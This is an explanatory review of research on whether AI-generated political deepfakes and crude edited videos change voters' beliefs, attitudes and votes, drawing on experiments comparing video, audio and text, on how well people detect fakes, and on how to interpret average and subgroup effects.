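# Do synthetic political videos change beliefs or deepen existing bias?

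## What counts as changing a belief?

A deepfake is an AI-generated video or audio recording in which a real person appears to say or do something they did not. The name comes from deep learning, the type of machine learning used to make the early examples. Early deepfakes took specialist knowledge to produce, but people can now make them with smartphone apps, as Weikmann, Egelhofer and Lecheler (2025) note in *Beyond Credibility*.

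Such material became part of ordinary campaigning in the United States during the 2026 midterm elections. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, had found 33 ads generated or enhanced with AI by May and at least 164 by early September (*Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican*, 2026). By 11 October the count had reached 220, with $137 million behind them, mostly from Republicans (Solender, *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true*, 2026). This spending is still a small share of the more than $10 billion that one media-tracking firm estimated for all campaign advertising (Dale Leal, *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign*, 2026).

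The usual fear is that voters will take synthetic political videos for real, think less of the politician and vote differently. The videos may instead mostly please people who already disliked the politician and leave everyone else's views unchanged. Telling these possibilities apart takes some care, because researchers use the word "effect" for several different things, and either possibility could produce the same average.

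### Synthetic video, deepfakes and cheapfakes

Synthetic video is video that AI has wholly or partly generated or altered, whether or not its maker means to deceive. In the 2026 race for governor of New York, Republican Bruce Blakeman's campaign released an ad in which an AI-generated Tooth Fairy struggles to find cash for children. The ad is synthetic video but not a deepfake, because it shows no real person. An ad for Stacy Garrity, the Republican candidate for governor of Pennsylvania, is a deepfake. In it, an AI-generated version of her opponent, Governor Josh Shapiro, thanks "big, beautiful data centers" for the ad and boasts of speeding up their construction after taking $5 million in contributions.

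Some cases are harder to classify because the words are real but the scene is not. In Texas, the campaign of the Republican Senate candidate Ken Paxton released a video showing his opponent, James Talarico, at a desk rewriting the Book of Genesis. Dale Leal reports that Talarico had made the remarks in the video, but in other settings, and that a notice of AI use appears at the 20-second mark. WYSO's *A GOP attack ad deepfakes Chuck Schumer with AI* (2025) describes a similar video that Senate Republicans made a year earlier, in which an AI-generated likeness of Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, repeats and grins over a sentence he really said. Both videos count as deepfakes because neither man did what the footage shows, but a viewer who correctly understands what Talarico once said has not acquired a false belief about his words.

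A cheapfake is a misleading video made without AI, by cutting, slowing or mislabelling footage or taking it out of context. One from 2019 cut part of the British politician Keir Starmer's answer in an interview. Paris and Donovan, who coined the term in *Deepfakes and Cheap Fakes*, apply it more broadly, including to lookalike actors and genuine footage of one event relabelled as another.

Definitions of "cheapfake" and "deepfake" vary, which matters when comparing results. Weikmann and colleagues reserve "cheapfake" for edited footage and put genuine footage with a false caption in a separate category. The European Union's AI Act, as Zolynski (2026) quotes it in *Deepfakes and Transparency Obligations*, applies "deep fake" to AI-made content that resembles existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. A realistic AI video of a flood in a real town would meet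 that definition even if it showed no identifiable people.

### From believing the clip to casting the vote

The simplest outcome to measure is credibility, or whether viewers think a video is authentic or its claim true. Many deepfake studies have centred on it, but it is a poor stand-in for the other outcomes, as an experiment by Weikmann and colleagues illustrates. In spring 2023 they showed 802 Austrian adults a Facebook post with a video of Ursula von der Leyen, President of the European Commission. One group saw a genuine clip from a 2021 interview in which she stresses the importance of Christian values in Europe. Another saw a deepfake of the same interview in which she appears to say that Christian refugees from Ukraine are particularly welcome. A professional imitator recorded the voice, and an app matched the lip movements to it. Two other groups saw cruder versions of the same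 falsehood.

Viewers rated the deepfake about one point less credible than the genuine clip on a seven-point scale. They nonetheless agreed more strongly that von der Leyen favours giving preference to Christian refugees (4.01 against 3.47) and scored her lower on a set of traits including honesty and fairness (3.54 against 4.06). The researchers found no sign that the effect on belief worked through credibility, so a person can apparently doubt a video and still come to believe some of it. The evidence is modest, because the differences were about half a point, measured minutes after viewing, and concerned one politician. The deepfake group also agreed no more than anyone else with three other false statements about EU refugee policy.

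The agreement question measured a false belief about an event or a person, which researchers also call a misperception. A person with a false memory also recalls having seen or heard the thing happen. Psychologists attribute false memories to the way people assemble memories from conversations, books and pictures and then forget which source supplied what. Even a badly doctored photograph can create a false memory. To detect one, researchers have to ask what people remember, because someone may believe a false claim without remembering the event it describes.

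The honesty and fairness ratings measure attitudes to the politician, which are a different kind of outcome from beliefs. Attitude change is a shift in how a viewer rates a politician, party or policy, and a change in belief need not produce one. In their research review *Don't Panic Yet* (2025), Simon and Altay report that fact-checks reliably reduce false beliefs but hardly alter feelings towards a candidate.

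Voting intention, meaning how people tell a survey they will vote, tends to move less than ratings of candidates. A supporter whose rating of a candidate slips from 80 to 72 out of 100 will very probably still vote for that candidate. Actual votes are harder still to study because ballots are secret. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) therefore ran online advertisements in a randomised experiment and compared the Democratic vote share by precinct. The ads drew more than 1.1 million impressions and had a very small effect.

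These outcomes are all effects on people who watch a fake. They don't include the liar's dividend, which is the benefit a politician gets from falsely calling genuine evidence fake.

### Why an average is not enough

Every viewer has two possible ratings of a politician, the one they would give after seeing a video and the one they would give without it. Nobody can observe both. Random assignment solves the problem for groups. If chance alone decides who sees the video, the people who see it and the people who do not will resemble each other in party, age, temper and everything else, apart from luck of the draw. The average effect is then a subtraction:

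average effect = mean rating among those shown the video − mean rating among those not shown it

A subgroup effect is the same subtraction within one group, such as the politician's supporters.

In a hypothetical group of 100 viewers, 40 oppose a politician, 20 are undecided and 40 support her. On a scale from 0 to 100, the opponents rate her at 20, the undecided at 50 and the supporters at 80, so the mean is 50. The table gives three ways these ratings could change after the group watches a video that attacks her.

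| | Opponents (40) | Undecided (20) | Supporters (40) | Overall mean | Gap between camps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the video | 20 | 50 | 80 | 50 | 60 |
| Uniform persuasion | 16 (−4) | 46 (−4) | 76 (−4) | 46 | 60 |
| Reinforcement | 12 (−8) | 46 (−4) | 80 (0) | 46 | 68 |
| Conversion | 20 (0) | 46 (−4) | 72 (−8) | 46 | 52 |

The average effect is −4 in every row, but the political effects differ. For reinforcement the sum is (40 × −8 + 20 × −4 + 40 × 0) ÷ 100, and for conversion the −8 and the 0 swap places. Under reinforcement the video mainly moves people who already leaned the way it pushes, and the camps end up 8 points further apart. Under conversion it lowers the politician's ratings most among her own side, and the camps end up 8 points closer. A study that gives only the average cannot show whether a video won people over or deepened existing dislike. The ratings also cannot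 show why a pattern arose. Reinforcement could come from motivated reasoning, the habit of judging evidence more leniently when it suits one's side, or from opponents paying more attention.

Subgroup effects would settle which row is right, but they are hard to measure precisely. Suppose 1,000 people take part, half of them see the video, and ratings vary equally within each camp. The difference between the opponents' and the supporters' effects then has more than twice the statistical uncertainty of the overall average effect. Estimating that difference as precisely as the average takes about five times as many people. A study large enough to find an average effect may therefore be far too small to detect reinforcement, so finding none is weak evidence that none occurred. A 0–100 scale may also hide some reinforcement, because an opponent who already rates the politician at 3 cannot fall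 by 8.

The opposite error is to search many subgroups after the fact until one shows an effect. Researchers guard against this by pre-registering their comparisons, which means publicly committing to them before seeing the data.

### How far ordinary campaigning moves people

A four-point shift means little without something to compare it with. Research on conventional political advertising provides a yardstick, and the numbers are small.

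Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, pooled 59 experiments they ran on 34,000 people during the 2016 US presidential campaign. In each of 29 weeks, they randomly assigned a new national sample to watch either current campaign ads or a placebo ad for car insurance. On average, a campaign ad moved the rating of its target by 0.049 points in the intended direction on a scale from 1 to 5, or about 1.2 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Voting intention moved by 0.7 percentage points, too little to distinguish from zero. The −4 in the example would be more than three times as large as the effect of a typical professional ad.

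Their results by party are less uniform than the article's title suggests. Democrats responded more to pro-Democratic ads (0.106) than to pro-Republican ones (−0.026), which looks like mild reinforcement, while Republicans responded about equally to both (0.039 and 0.048). The researchers could reject the hypothesis that all subgroups reacted alike for favourability ratings but not for voting intention, though the *Errata* to the article change the p-value for voting intention from 0.96 to 0.096, much closer to the threshold. They estimated the standard deviation of the subgroup effects on favourability at 0.15 points and call the variation small. On the 0–100 scale, that is nearly 4 points, about the spread across camps in the reinforcement and conversion rows above. Individual ads may well have moved some groups more than others, but with no consistent partisan direction.

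*The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) is the main source on contact in the field. Kalla and Broockman combined 40 existing field experiments on mail, phone calls, canvassing and advertising with nine of their own, all on real campaigns. Their best estimate of the effect on people's choice of candidate in a general election is zero. From the existing experiments, they estimated that contact in the last two months before the election persuades about 1 voter in 800, or 1 in 175 on the most optimistic reading. With their own studies added, personal contact such as door-to-door canvassing shifted the vote by 0.58 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.50 to 1.66.

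Persuasion did occur elsewhere. In a 2015 Democratic primary for mayor of Philadelphia, a canvass six weeks before the vote raised support for the endorsed candidate by about 11 points. Contact many months before a general election also often had an effect when researchers measured it immediately, but the effect then faded. Kalla and Broockman's explanation is that voters near a general election already know each candidate's party and have heard most of the arguments, so one more leaflet adds nothing.

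That explanation is also a reason to be cautious about applying the zero effect to deepfakes. A fabricated confession is new to voters, so it might work where a leaflet repeating known positions does not, at least until somebody exposes it.

Small effects per person could also add up. Coppock and colleagues measured the effect of one extra ad rather than a whole campaign, and Hewitt and colleagues (2024) point to research suggesting that large amounts of television advertising can matter in close races. However, Simon and Altay cite an experiment in which 1.7 million persuadable voters saw an average of 754 political ads each over eight months, with minimal results.

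### What each kind of study can show

In a survey experiment, researchers choose who sees the video, make sure they watch it and question them straight afterwards. This design isolates cause and effect well and, with enough participants, can show whether the effect differs between political camps. But it tends to overstate the video's effect, because participants pay attention, hear no opponent's reply and answer before the effect can fade. The drop in von der Leyen's ratings is equivalent to nearly 9 points on a 0–100 scale, about seven times the typical ad effect in 2016, and part of that difference may come from the experimental setting. The estimate is also imprecise, with a confidence interval from about 1 point to 16.

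Field experiments also assign people at random, but they deliver the message in ordinary life, where people ignore things, argue and forget. They come closest to measuring what a campaign gains. But detecting effects this small takes very large numbers of participants, and a researcher can hardly release a fabricated video of a real candidate into a live election. Weikmann and colleagues took precautions to keep even their survey clips from spreading, and afterwards told every participant that von der Leyen had never made the statement. Most knowledge about deepfakes therefore comes from surveys.

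Election case studies examine fakes that circulated among real voters. They can establish who made a video, how far it spread and how the target responded. But they lack a control group because, as The New Republic notes in *Do Political Ads Even Work*, nobody can run the same campaign twice. A candidate who loses narrowly a week after a deepfake appears might have lost anyway. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes more generally that it is hard to trace a change in the outcome of an already complex process to generative AI.

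## Are deepfakes believed more than the same lie in text or audio?

A survey experiment can test fairly cleanly whether the format of a lie affects belief. Researchers invent one false story, present it to different groups as a video, an audio recording or text, and compare how many people in each group believe it. Because the story stays the same, any difference beyond chance should come from the format. The comparison matters because political smears are much older than deepfakes. If a written lie fools as large a share of its audience as a deepfake does, the technology mainly changes how many people the lie reaches.

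### Why video should have an advantage

The usual reason to expect video to be believed more than text or audio is the realism heuristic, a mental shortcut that leads people to trust a message more when its form resembles direct experience. Someone watching footage of a politician taking a bribe sees and hears much of what a witness in the room would, while a reader has only the writer's word for it. A deepfake resembles direct experience in the same way, even though the event never happened.

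In *Deepfakes and Disinformation*, Chadwick mentions two related ideas that suggest the same thing. The picture superiority effect is the tendency to remember pictures better than words, and fluency is how easily people take something in. Information that is easy to process feels familiar, and people tend to judge familiar things as true.

However, a video also gives a sceptical viewer more to check. A reader can judge a fabricated quotation only by whether it sounds like something the politician would say, but a viewer can also notice a wrong accent, lips out of sync with the words or odd lighting on a face. As Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2022) point out in *Human Detection of Political Speech Deepfakes across Transcripts, Audio, and Video*, the realism heuristic therefore predicts an advantage for fabricated video only when viewers see no obvious distortion.

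### The same lie in different formats

Barari, Lucas and Munger (2025), in *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, made this comparison in autumn 2020 with a nationally representative sample of 5,724 Americans. Their target was Senator Elizabeth Warren, who had run for the Democratic presidential nomination that year. A professional impersonator performed several invented scandals in a kitchen like the one in Warren's campaign videos. The researchers based the scripts on past "hot mic" incidents, in which a politician says something damaging without realising a microphone is on, and aimed for remarks Warren might plausibly have made. Industry partners helped them turn the performances into deepfakes.

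Each participant scrolled through a mock Facebook feed of real stories about the primary candidates. Any additional item was assigned at random. Some people got the scandal as a deepfake video, some as audio and some as a text headline. Others got a comedy-style skit that was open about the impersonation, a real attack ad against Warren, or nothing extra.

The deepfake video deceived 42% of those who saw it, the audio 44% and the text 42%, according to WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*. These differences are too small to distinguish from chance. Nieman Lab reported somewhat higher figures from an earlier draft of the article, with 47% for video, 48% for audio and 43% for text. That draft counted people as deceived if they were more confident that the clip was real than that it was not. By the same measure, the skit deceived 30%, though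 it made no attempt to hide the impersonation. Some of the people the deepfake deceived would apparently have believed almost anything in the feed, so the deepfake itself added less to belief than these figures suggest.

The evidence that format makes no difference is much weaker for feelings towards Warren than for belief. In the draft, people who saw the deepfake rated Warren 4.5 points lower on a 0–100 scale than people who saw no scandal. The deepfake lowered ratings by 2.9 points more than the text did (p = 0.06) and by 2.6 points more than the audio did (p = 0.09). The researchers treated both gaps as null results because neither reached the conventional threshold of 0.05. But the first estimate is compatible with anything from no difference to the deepfake lowering ratings by about six points more than the text.

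The deepfake also did not do significantly more damage than the genuine attack ad. Republicans believed the scandals more readily than Democrats did, but the format made little difference within each party.

A vivid video also seems well suited to planting false memories. In *An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream*, Murphy, Ching and colleagues (2025) tested this with political deepfakes that they had a first-year undergraduate make quickly with easily available online tools. The fabricated scandals concerned Simon Harris, Ireland's deputy prime minister, and Mary Lou McDonald, an opposition leader.

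The 443 participants, all living in Ireland, each saw one fabricated story between two true ones. After each story, the researchers asked participants whether they remembered the event, what they thought of the politician and whether they would vote for that politician. Hedrih (2025), in *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters*, reports that 6% falsely remembered the scandal when it came as text, 14% when it came as audio or video, and 25% when a student had used a paid service to make a better-quality version.

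These figures seem to support the realism heuristic, but the study was small. If the participants were split evenly across the four versions, each percentage would be based on about 110 people. The gap between 6% and 25% would then be hard to attribute to chance, but the gap between 6% and 14% would be borderline.

Voting intentions did not follow the same order. By Hedrih's account, the paid-service deepfake reduced willingness to vote for Harris by 23% and the audio alone reduced it by 31%, though the researchers' abstract gives the largest drop as 20%. The deepfakes of McDonald had no effect on voting intentions. The effect may therefore depend on the scandal or the politician as much as on the format, and the researchers concluded that their deepfakes were not consistently more effective than simple text.

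Other experiments from University College Cork, where Murphy works, suggest that deepfakes and text are about equally likely to create false memories. In one with more than 2,000 people, the fakes showed Harris, McDonald or Micheál Martin saying something damaging about housing. According to The Journal's *People who watched deepfakes of Irish politicians formed false memories*, 23% of those who saw the deepfake later falsely remembered the story, against 22% of those who read it. Voting intentions dropped 13% with text and 4% with the deepfake. *Deepfake false memories* compared text, text with a photograph and text with a deepfake in two experiments with 682 people in all, and the deepfake was not consistently better at creating false memories.

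A few studies have found that fake video has a stronger effect than text. Groh and colleagues describe an experiment in which people found three false news stories more credible as video than as text or audio. In *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, Dan (2025) found that fake videos damaged an innocent politician's reputation while text-only fakes did not. Ching, Twomey and colleagues (2025), in *Can deepfakes manipulate us?*, reviewed 22 studies published up to April 2024 and judged the evidence that deepfakes are uniquely persuasive inconclusive. Many of the experiments had no text version for comparison, so they could show that a deepfake had an effect but not whether the same lie in text would have had it too.

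### Flaws that viewers can see and hear

The realism heuristic should have its largest effect with genuine footage, which contains no signs of fabrication. In *The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text*, Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues (2021) tested 72 genuine clips on 7,609 Americans, using 48 political ads and 24 popular YouTube videos about Covid-19. For each message, each participant was randomly assigned to watch the clip, read a transcript that also described the images, or receive nothing.

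The researchers measured belief and persuasion separately. For a clip of Senator Bernie Sanders, they asked participants whether he had really said that public college tuition should be free, and then whether they agreed that it should be.

Compared with the transcript, video raised belief that the event had happened by 0.26 standard deviations for the political ads and 0.28 for the Covid-19 clips. At that size, the average viewer believed more strongly than roughly 60% of readers. Video's advantage in persuasion was about a third as large, at 0.08 and 0.11 standard deviations, which puts the average viewer above only 53 or 54% of readers. The largest gain in persuasion for any of the 72 clips was smaller than the smallest gain in belief.

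Video's true advantage over text may be even smaller, because transcripts are dull to read and a good newspaper article might have compared better with the video. But the realism heuristic does seem to affect belief, at least for genuine footage.

Groh and colleagues measured how much the flaws that fakes usually have help people spot them. They first released the paper in 2022 and later expanded it to five pre-registered experiments with 2,215 recruited participants. In the first, 501 people judged 32 short speeches by Donald Trump and Joe Biden. Half were genuine. For the other half, professional impersonators recorded invented scripts, and software matched the presidents' lips to the words. Each speech appeared in one of seven forms, from a transcript alone to video with sound.

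Participants were right 57% of the time with transcripts, 64% with silent video, 81% with audio and 86% with video and sound, compared with 50% for random guessing. Most of the improvement came from hearing the voice. The four formats ranked in the same order among more than 41,000 people who found the experiment online on their own.

The third experiment, with 1,006 people, used visually improved fakes and synthetic voices instead of impersonators. Accuracy was lower but again rose with each added channel, from 58% for transcripts to 65% for audio and 74% for video with sound. People who watched the full video were about 12 percentage points more likely to recognise a genuine speech than those who read the transcript, and 27 points more likely to spot a fabricated one. The improvement was similar whether a fifth or four-fifths of the speeches were fake. Video increased belief in true speeches,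 as it did for Wittenberg and colleagues, and reduced belief in false ones.

People in these experiments knew they were looking for fakes, unlike people scrolling through a feed. In the fifth experiment, the researchers therefore asked 200 people only what came to mind after each item, and three annotators marked which replies expressed suspicion. Participants expressed suspicion in 32% of replies to deepfake videos, 13% of replies to fake audio and 7% of replies to fabricated transcripts, compared with 6% of replies to genuine videos. The share of people who don't suspect a deepfake video may be higher on social media, because each participant had to spend at least 30 seconds on an item and write at least 50 characters about it.

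The fourth experiment approximated a deepfake with flawless visuals by pairing real footage of 16 speeches with either the president's own voice or an impersonator's. Participants had to say which voice they heard. They caught the impersonator about 85% of the time from the audio alone, but only about 75% of the time when they also saw the footage. The convincing footage made a false voice more believable, an example of the realism heuristic.

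Synthetic video can also be less believable when it is poorly made. In *Is Seeing Believing?*, Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues (2026) showed 365 Americans an educational video about viruses, either as recorded or with an AI-generated face, an AI-generated narration or both. Viewers rated the video as less accurate, authentic and believable when it had traces of fabrication, but they learned about as much from it as from the original.

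Video's resemblance to real life thus makes a deepfake more believable, while visible flaws make it less so. The equal deception rates for the Warren scandals could mean that format does not matter, or that these two effects canceled out in 2020. If they canceled out, video should deceive more people than text as the flaws disappear. The higher rate of false memories for the paid-service deepfakes in Ireland would fit that explanation.

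### Fakes made with current generators

The test videos are older than the studies' publication dates suggest. Barari and colleagues' article, published in April 2025, used fakes from 2020. Groh and colleagues' expanded paper, published in 2024, used software that changes the mouth in existing footage and works best when the speaker faces the camera and hardly moves. Wegmann and colleagues, writing in March 2026, collected their data in 2023 using an animated face of 256 by 256 pixels pasted into a larger video. Current generators can create an entire scene from a written description or a single image, so results about misaligned lips and blurred edges may no longer apply.

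*DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) presents a collection of 271 genuine clips of people speaking to a camera, at a podium or in a studio, and 2,420 synthetic versions from seven generators released between July 2025 and March 2026. Viewers identified 52.6% of the synthetic clips as fake, compared with 74.5% and 69.8% of the fakes in two other recent collections, which contain mainly manipulated faces and voices rather than whole generated scenes. They recognised genuine clips about equally well in all three collections. Since the comparison comes from a single study, the lower detection rate is probably due to the newer fakes and not to a different kind of viewer or question.

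The 52.6% figure, which the researchers describe as near chance, is misleading on its own. The same viewers accepted 76% of the genuine clips as real and only 47% of the synthetic ones. If they had been guessing, they would have accepted both at the same rate. A better measure is the gap between the two rates, which is zero for someone who flips a coin or calls everything real. The table gives that gap for four sets of fakes. The first two come from the second experiment by Groh and colleagues, and the last comes from Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*.

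| Fakes that viewers judged | Fakes accepted as real | Genuine clips accepted as real | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presidents, lip-synced to an impersonator, with sound (Groh and colleagues) | 17% | 86% | 69 |
| Presidents, lip-synced to a synthetic voice, with sound (Groh and colleagues) | 28% | 86% | 58 |
| Public speakers, fully generated, silent (Shykula and colleagues) | 47% | 76% | 29 |
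| Films, history and landscapes, made with Google's Veo 3, silent (Sarfraz and colleagues) | 57% | 64% | 7 |

The studies in the table differ in more than the age of their fakes, so age alone can't explain the decline. Sarfraz and colleagues had 87 participants and only six Veo 3 clips, none of which showed a political speech. Their participants easily spotted clips that another program had animated from still images (79%), so the method of generation mattered a great deal. In *FakeParts* (2025), 80 people judged a mixture of fully and partly generated clips with 75.3% accuracy, although clips from newer systems such as Veo 2 were harder. *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026) reports that people caught 72% of deepfakes and recognised 79% of real videos, and were equally confident when judging both.

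The results in the last two rows might also have been better if the videos had sound. Neither Shykula and colleagues nor Sarfraz and colleagues played any, and Groh and colleagues' participants did far better once they could hear the speaker. But voices are becoming a weaker clue. The presidential deepfakes were noticeably harder to catch when a synthetic voice replaced the impersonator's, and Sarfraz and colleagues cite research in which listeners took a cloned voice for the real person's about 80% of the time. Veo 3 can also generate speech that matches the lips.

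Voters might also notice a wrong gesture in a fake video of a president, because they have seen the president's real gestures hundreds of times. Most clips in the DF26 collection show people whom viewers would not know. The collection also has no official statements made with commercial generators, because the researchers did not want to break the platform's rules. The DF26 results may therefore understate how well voters can detect a fake of a well-known politician.

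However, the 24 participants in *You Can't Spot a Deepfake?* (2026) caught only 23% of the deepfakes of people they recognised. The study was very small and used existing collections of deepfakes. It also offers an alternative explanation, that generators may have had more footage of famous people to learn from.

Averages are also a poor guide to a deliberate attack, because someone trying to damage a candidate can make many clips and release only the best. Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Is this real?*, report that human detection rates for video deepfakes ranged from 58% to 89% in earlier studies. In one study, viewers detected 71% of the easy clips and 25% of the very difficult ones. Groh and colleagues suggest that the political danger may lie in a single highly polished video rather than the typical deepfake.

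It is still unclear how better fakes would compare with text, because none of the experiments above that tested fake video against fake text used generators from 2025 or 2026. The genuine clips in Wittenberg and colleagues' experiments offer a rough guide. A fake that viewers cannot tell from real footage should gain about as much over text as real footage does, which would mean a modest advantage in belief and a small one in persuasion. This is an extrapolation, and a shocking invented confession may persuade differently from an ordinary political ad. Utah Valley University researchers found that deepfakes scored as high as real videos or higher on the speaker's trustworthiness, knowledge and persuasiveness, according to KSL's *AI deepfake media can sway public opinion as effectively as real media*.

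Video's advantage could also shrink if people stop trusting video in general. Viewers in Shykula and colleagues' study rejected about a quarter of the genuine clips, and those in Sarfraz and colleagues' study rejected more than a third. Genuine landscapes had the lowest acceptance rate, at less than half. Viewers who suspect all footage no longer treat it as direct experience, so the realism heuristic has little effect on them. Real videos would then lose their advantage over headlines along with fake ones.

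Video may still do more harm in total by reaching more people. Wittenberg and colleagues assigned participants what to view, but they note that on social media a video may get the attention of someone who would scroll past a paragraph. Chadwick adds that people are more likely to share images and videos than text. In *Sure Enough to Share?* (2026), which used Sora 2, Veo 3 and Midjourney clips on health, environmental and entertainment topics, people who overestimated how well they could spot AI-generated video were also more inclined to share the clips. A deepfake could therefore mislead more voters than a headline even if it is no more convincing, and experiments that assign what people view cannot detect this.

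## Do AI-made fakes do more damage than crude edits?

In May 2019 a video spread on social media in which Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, seemed to slur her words as if drunk. The video was made without AI. Pelosi had given a speech in Washington accusing President Trump of a cover-up, and someone had slowed the recording to about 75% of its original speed, according to The Washington Post's *Faked Nancy Pelosi videos, slowed to make her appear drunk* (2019). Slowing a recording that much normally lowers the voice by about five semitones, so the editor apparently raised the pitch to make Pelosi sound like herself. Associated Press journalists (2019) who had followed the speech said she appeared coherent throughout.

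One copy of the doctored Pelosi video, on a Facebook page called Politics WatchDog, had more than 1.4 million views within about a day. By 27 May the video had 2.8 million, Nichols (2019) reports in *After doctored Pelosi video, expert warns of unchecked ‘misinformation campaigns’*. Trump's lawyer Rudy Giuliani shared it and later deleted his post. Many commenters called Pelosi drunk, but it is unclear from the comments whether the clip lowered anyone's opinion of her, because the people who wrote them may have disliked her already. Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert who analysed the video, thought too many people were ready to believe the worst of those they disagree with.

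Trump shared an even simpler video, a Fox Business compilation of moments when Pelosi stumbled over or repeated her words. Farid told Nichols that the same kind of editing would make anyone who talks that much look bad.

If crude edits harm a politician as much as deepfakes do, AI adds less to political deception than its novelty suggests. Testing this requires an experiment that presents the same false claim as both a deepfake and a crude edit.

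### The same lie, cheap and deep

Few researchers have compared deepfakes with crude edits. The Austrian experiment by Weikmann and colleagues included two versions of the lie about Ursula von der Leyen that needed no AI. In one, the genuine interview clip ran unchanged under a caption claiming that she "openly admits" that only Christian refugees from Ukraine are welcome. For the other, the researchers spliced in audio from a different interview, in which she had said that Christian refugees were welcome. The deepfake made her appear to state the preference more explicitly. All three versions carried the same false caption. Participants answered on scales from 1 to 7.

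| Version of the post | Credibility of the post | Belief that she favours Christian refugees | Rating of her integrity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine clip, accurate caption | 3.78 | 3.47 | 4.06 |
| Genuine clip, false caption | 3.36 | 3.87 | 3.85 |
| Spliced audio, false caption | 3.28 | 4.25 | 3.75 |
| Deepfake, false caption | 2.73 | 4.01 | 3.54 |

The spliced clip and the deepfake both strengthened the false belief, and the small difference between them could easily be chance. The false caption alone had a smaller effect, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. Hearing von der Leyen apparently say the words seems to have mattered more than how the researchers produced them. Viewers found the deepfake less credible than every other version. The article gives its credibility as 2.37, but the confidence intervals fit only 2.73, so two digits are probably swapped. The deepfake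 ranks lowest with either figure.

The deepfake and the splice did not differ reliably in how much they lowered integrity ratings. Compared with the genuine clip, the deepfake lowered ratings by 0.52 points and the splice by 0.31, and the margin of error for comparing two groups in this experiment was about 0.46. Only the deepfake's drop exceeded that margin, but the 0.21-point gap between the two fakes is well within it.

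In *Cheap Versus Deep Manipulation*, a study in the Netherlands, Hameleers (2024) also found deepfakes less credible than cheapfakes. His fakes showed a conservative Dutch politician giving a radical speech that blamed immigrants for most of the country's problems, according to *Future-Proofing Elections Against Deepfake Disinformation*, a literature review by the civil society alliance CIVICUS. Neither kind of fake was more credible than the same message in writing. Hameleers tested cheapfakes in one experiment and deepfakes in another, so his comparison of the two is less reliable than one from a single randomised experiment.

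Dan tested several fake videos in a study with 2,085 participants. The videos suggested that an innocent politician was involved in a sex, corruption or prejudice scandal. Both deepfakes and crude edits substantially damaged the politician's reputation, as measured by participants' attitudes, emotions and voting intentions. Text-only versions of the scandals did no such damage. A journalistic fact-check reduced the harm from the videos and sometimes removed it.

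These experiments give no good evidence that a deepfake harms its target more than a cheapfake with the same message. But they may understate what AI can do now. Weikmann and colleagues think that a better deepfake than theirs might have been more credible and created a stronger false belief. They cite other experiments in which viewers found high-quality deepfakes as credible as genuine footage.

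Better generators could make deepfakes as credible as cheapfakes, and perhaps more credible. Any lead would probably be modest, though, because in the Austrian experiment even the genuine clip scored only half a point above the spliced cheapfake.

### Genuine footage with a false story

The least technical method is to lie about what unedited footage shows. Hameleers and van der Meer (2026), in *Beyond textual disinformation*, compared this method with AI-generated still images and with plain text. In December 2023 they showed 982 American adults mocked-up news articles on two subjects. One false story said that a missile had struck MH370, the Malaysian airliner that disappeared in 2014, and the other announced an invented peace deal between the Russian and Ukrainian presidents. They randomly assigned participants to read the stories as text alone, with an AI image, or with real video taken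 out of context, while comparison groups saw authentic content.

For the MH370 story, the format made no difference to credibility, emotions or willingness to engage with the story. For the Ukraine story, people found the real video more credible than the text and, by a smaller margin, than the AI images. The video also made them more inclined to engage with the story than the text did, but their emotional reactions were the same.

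Hameleers and van der Meer attribute the difference to the topics, because real footage out of context can look like good evidence on a polarising issue. The supply of real footage probably matters too, since cameras have recorded both presidents many times but nobody filmed the end of MH370. The AI material consisted of stills from 2023, so the experiment does not show how an AI-generated video of the two men signing a treaty would have performed. It also did not measure harm to a politician.

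### Why video beat text in Dan's experiment

Dan's gap between video and text is unusual. Barari and colleagues found that a deepfake of Elizabeth Warren deceived no more people than the same scandal in text. *How persuasive are political cheapfakes disseminated via social media?* (2025) reports two experiments, with 874 and 733 participants, in which cheapfakes made by video editing were no more credible than text or images. False stories could lower support for the politician they attacked, but richer formats did not strengthen the effect. Several differences between the experiments could explain the disagreement.

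| Experiment | Target or subject | False content | Number of messages | Outcomes | Did video outdo text? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dan | Fictitious politician | Sex, corruption and prejudice scandals | Several | Attitudes, emotions, voting intentions | Yes |
| Barari and colleagues | Elizabeth Warren | Scandalous remarks | Several | Belief, feelings towards Warren | Not reliably |
| *An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream* | Simon Harris and Mary Lou McDonald | Scandals | Two | False memories, voting intentions | Not consistently |
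| Hameleers | Conservative Dutch politician | Anti-immigration speech | One theme | Credibility | No |
| Hameleers and van der Meer | MH370 and Ukraine | Missile strike, peace deal | Two | Credibility, engagement, emotions | Only for Ukraine |

The most obvious difference is how famous the politician was. Dan's politician was fictitious, as Weikmann and colleagues point out, so participants had no earlier opinion to weigh against the fake. Suppose a viewer's rating of a politician is the average of all their impressions, each scored from 0 to 100, and a scandal scores 0. A viewer with one earlier impression of 50 drops to 25, while a viewer with 49 earlier impressions averaging 50 drops only to 49. Researchers could detect a difference between formats when the drop is 25 points, but would struggle to when it is one point.

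Viewers also have less to check when they don't know the politician. Groh and colleagues found that people caught fake presidential speeches mainly by the voice, but nobody knows how a fictitious politician sounds. This could make both cheapfakes and deepfakes easier to believe. The politician's unfamiliarity may also explain why text did no damage in Dan's experiment, since readers might dismiss an unsupported accusation against a stranger but accept a video as proof.

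The type of scandal could also matter, because Wittenberg and colleagues found that video's main advantage over text was in convincing people that an event had happened. A sex or corruption scandal depends on whether something happened, whereas a written quotation may be enough to persuade people of a politician's position on immigration. But Barari and colleagues also used scandals, so this cannot be the whole explanation.

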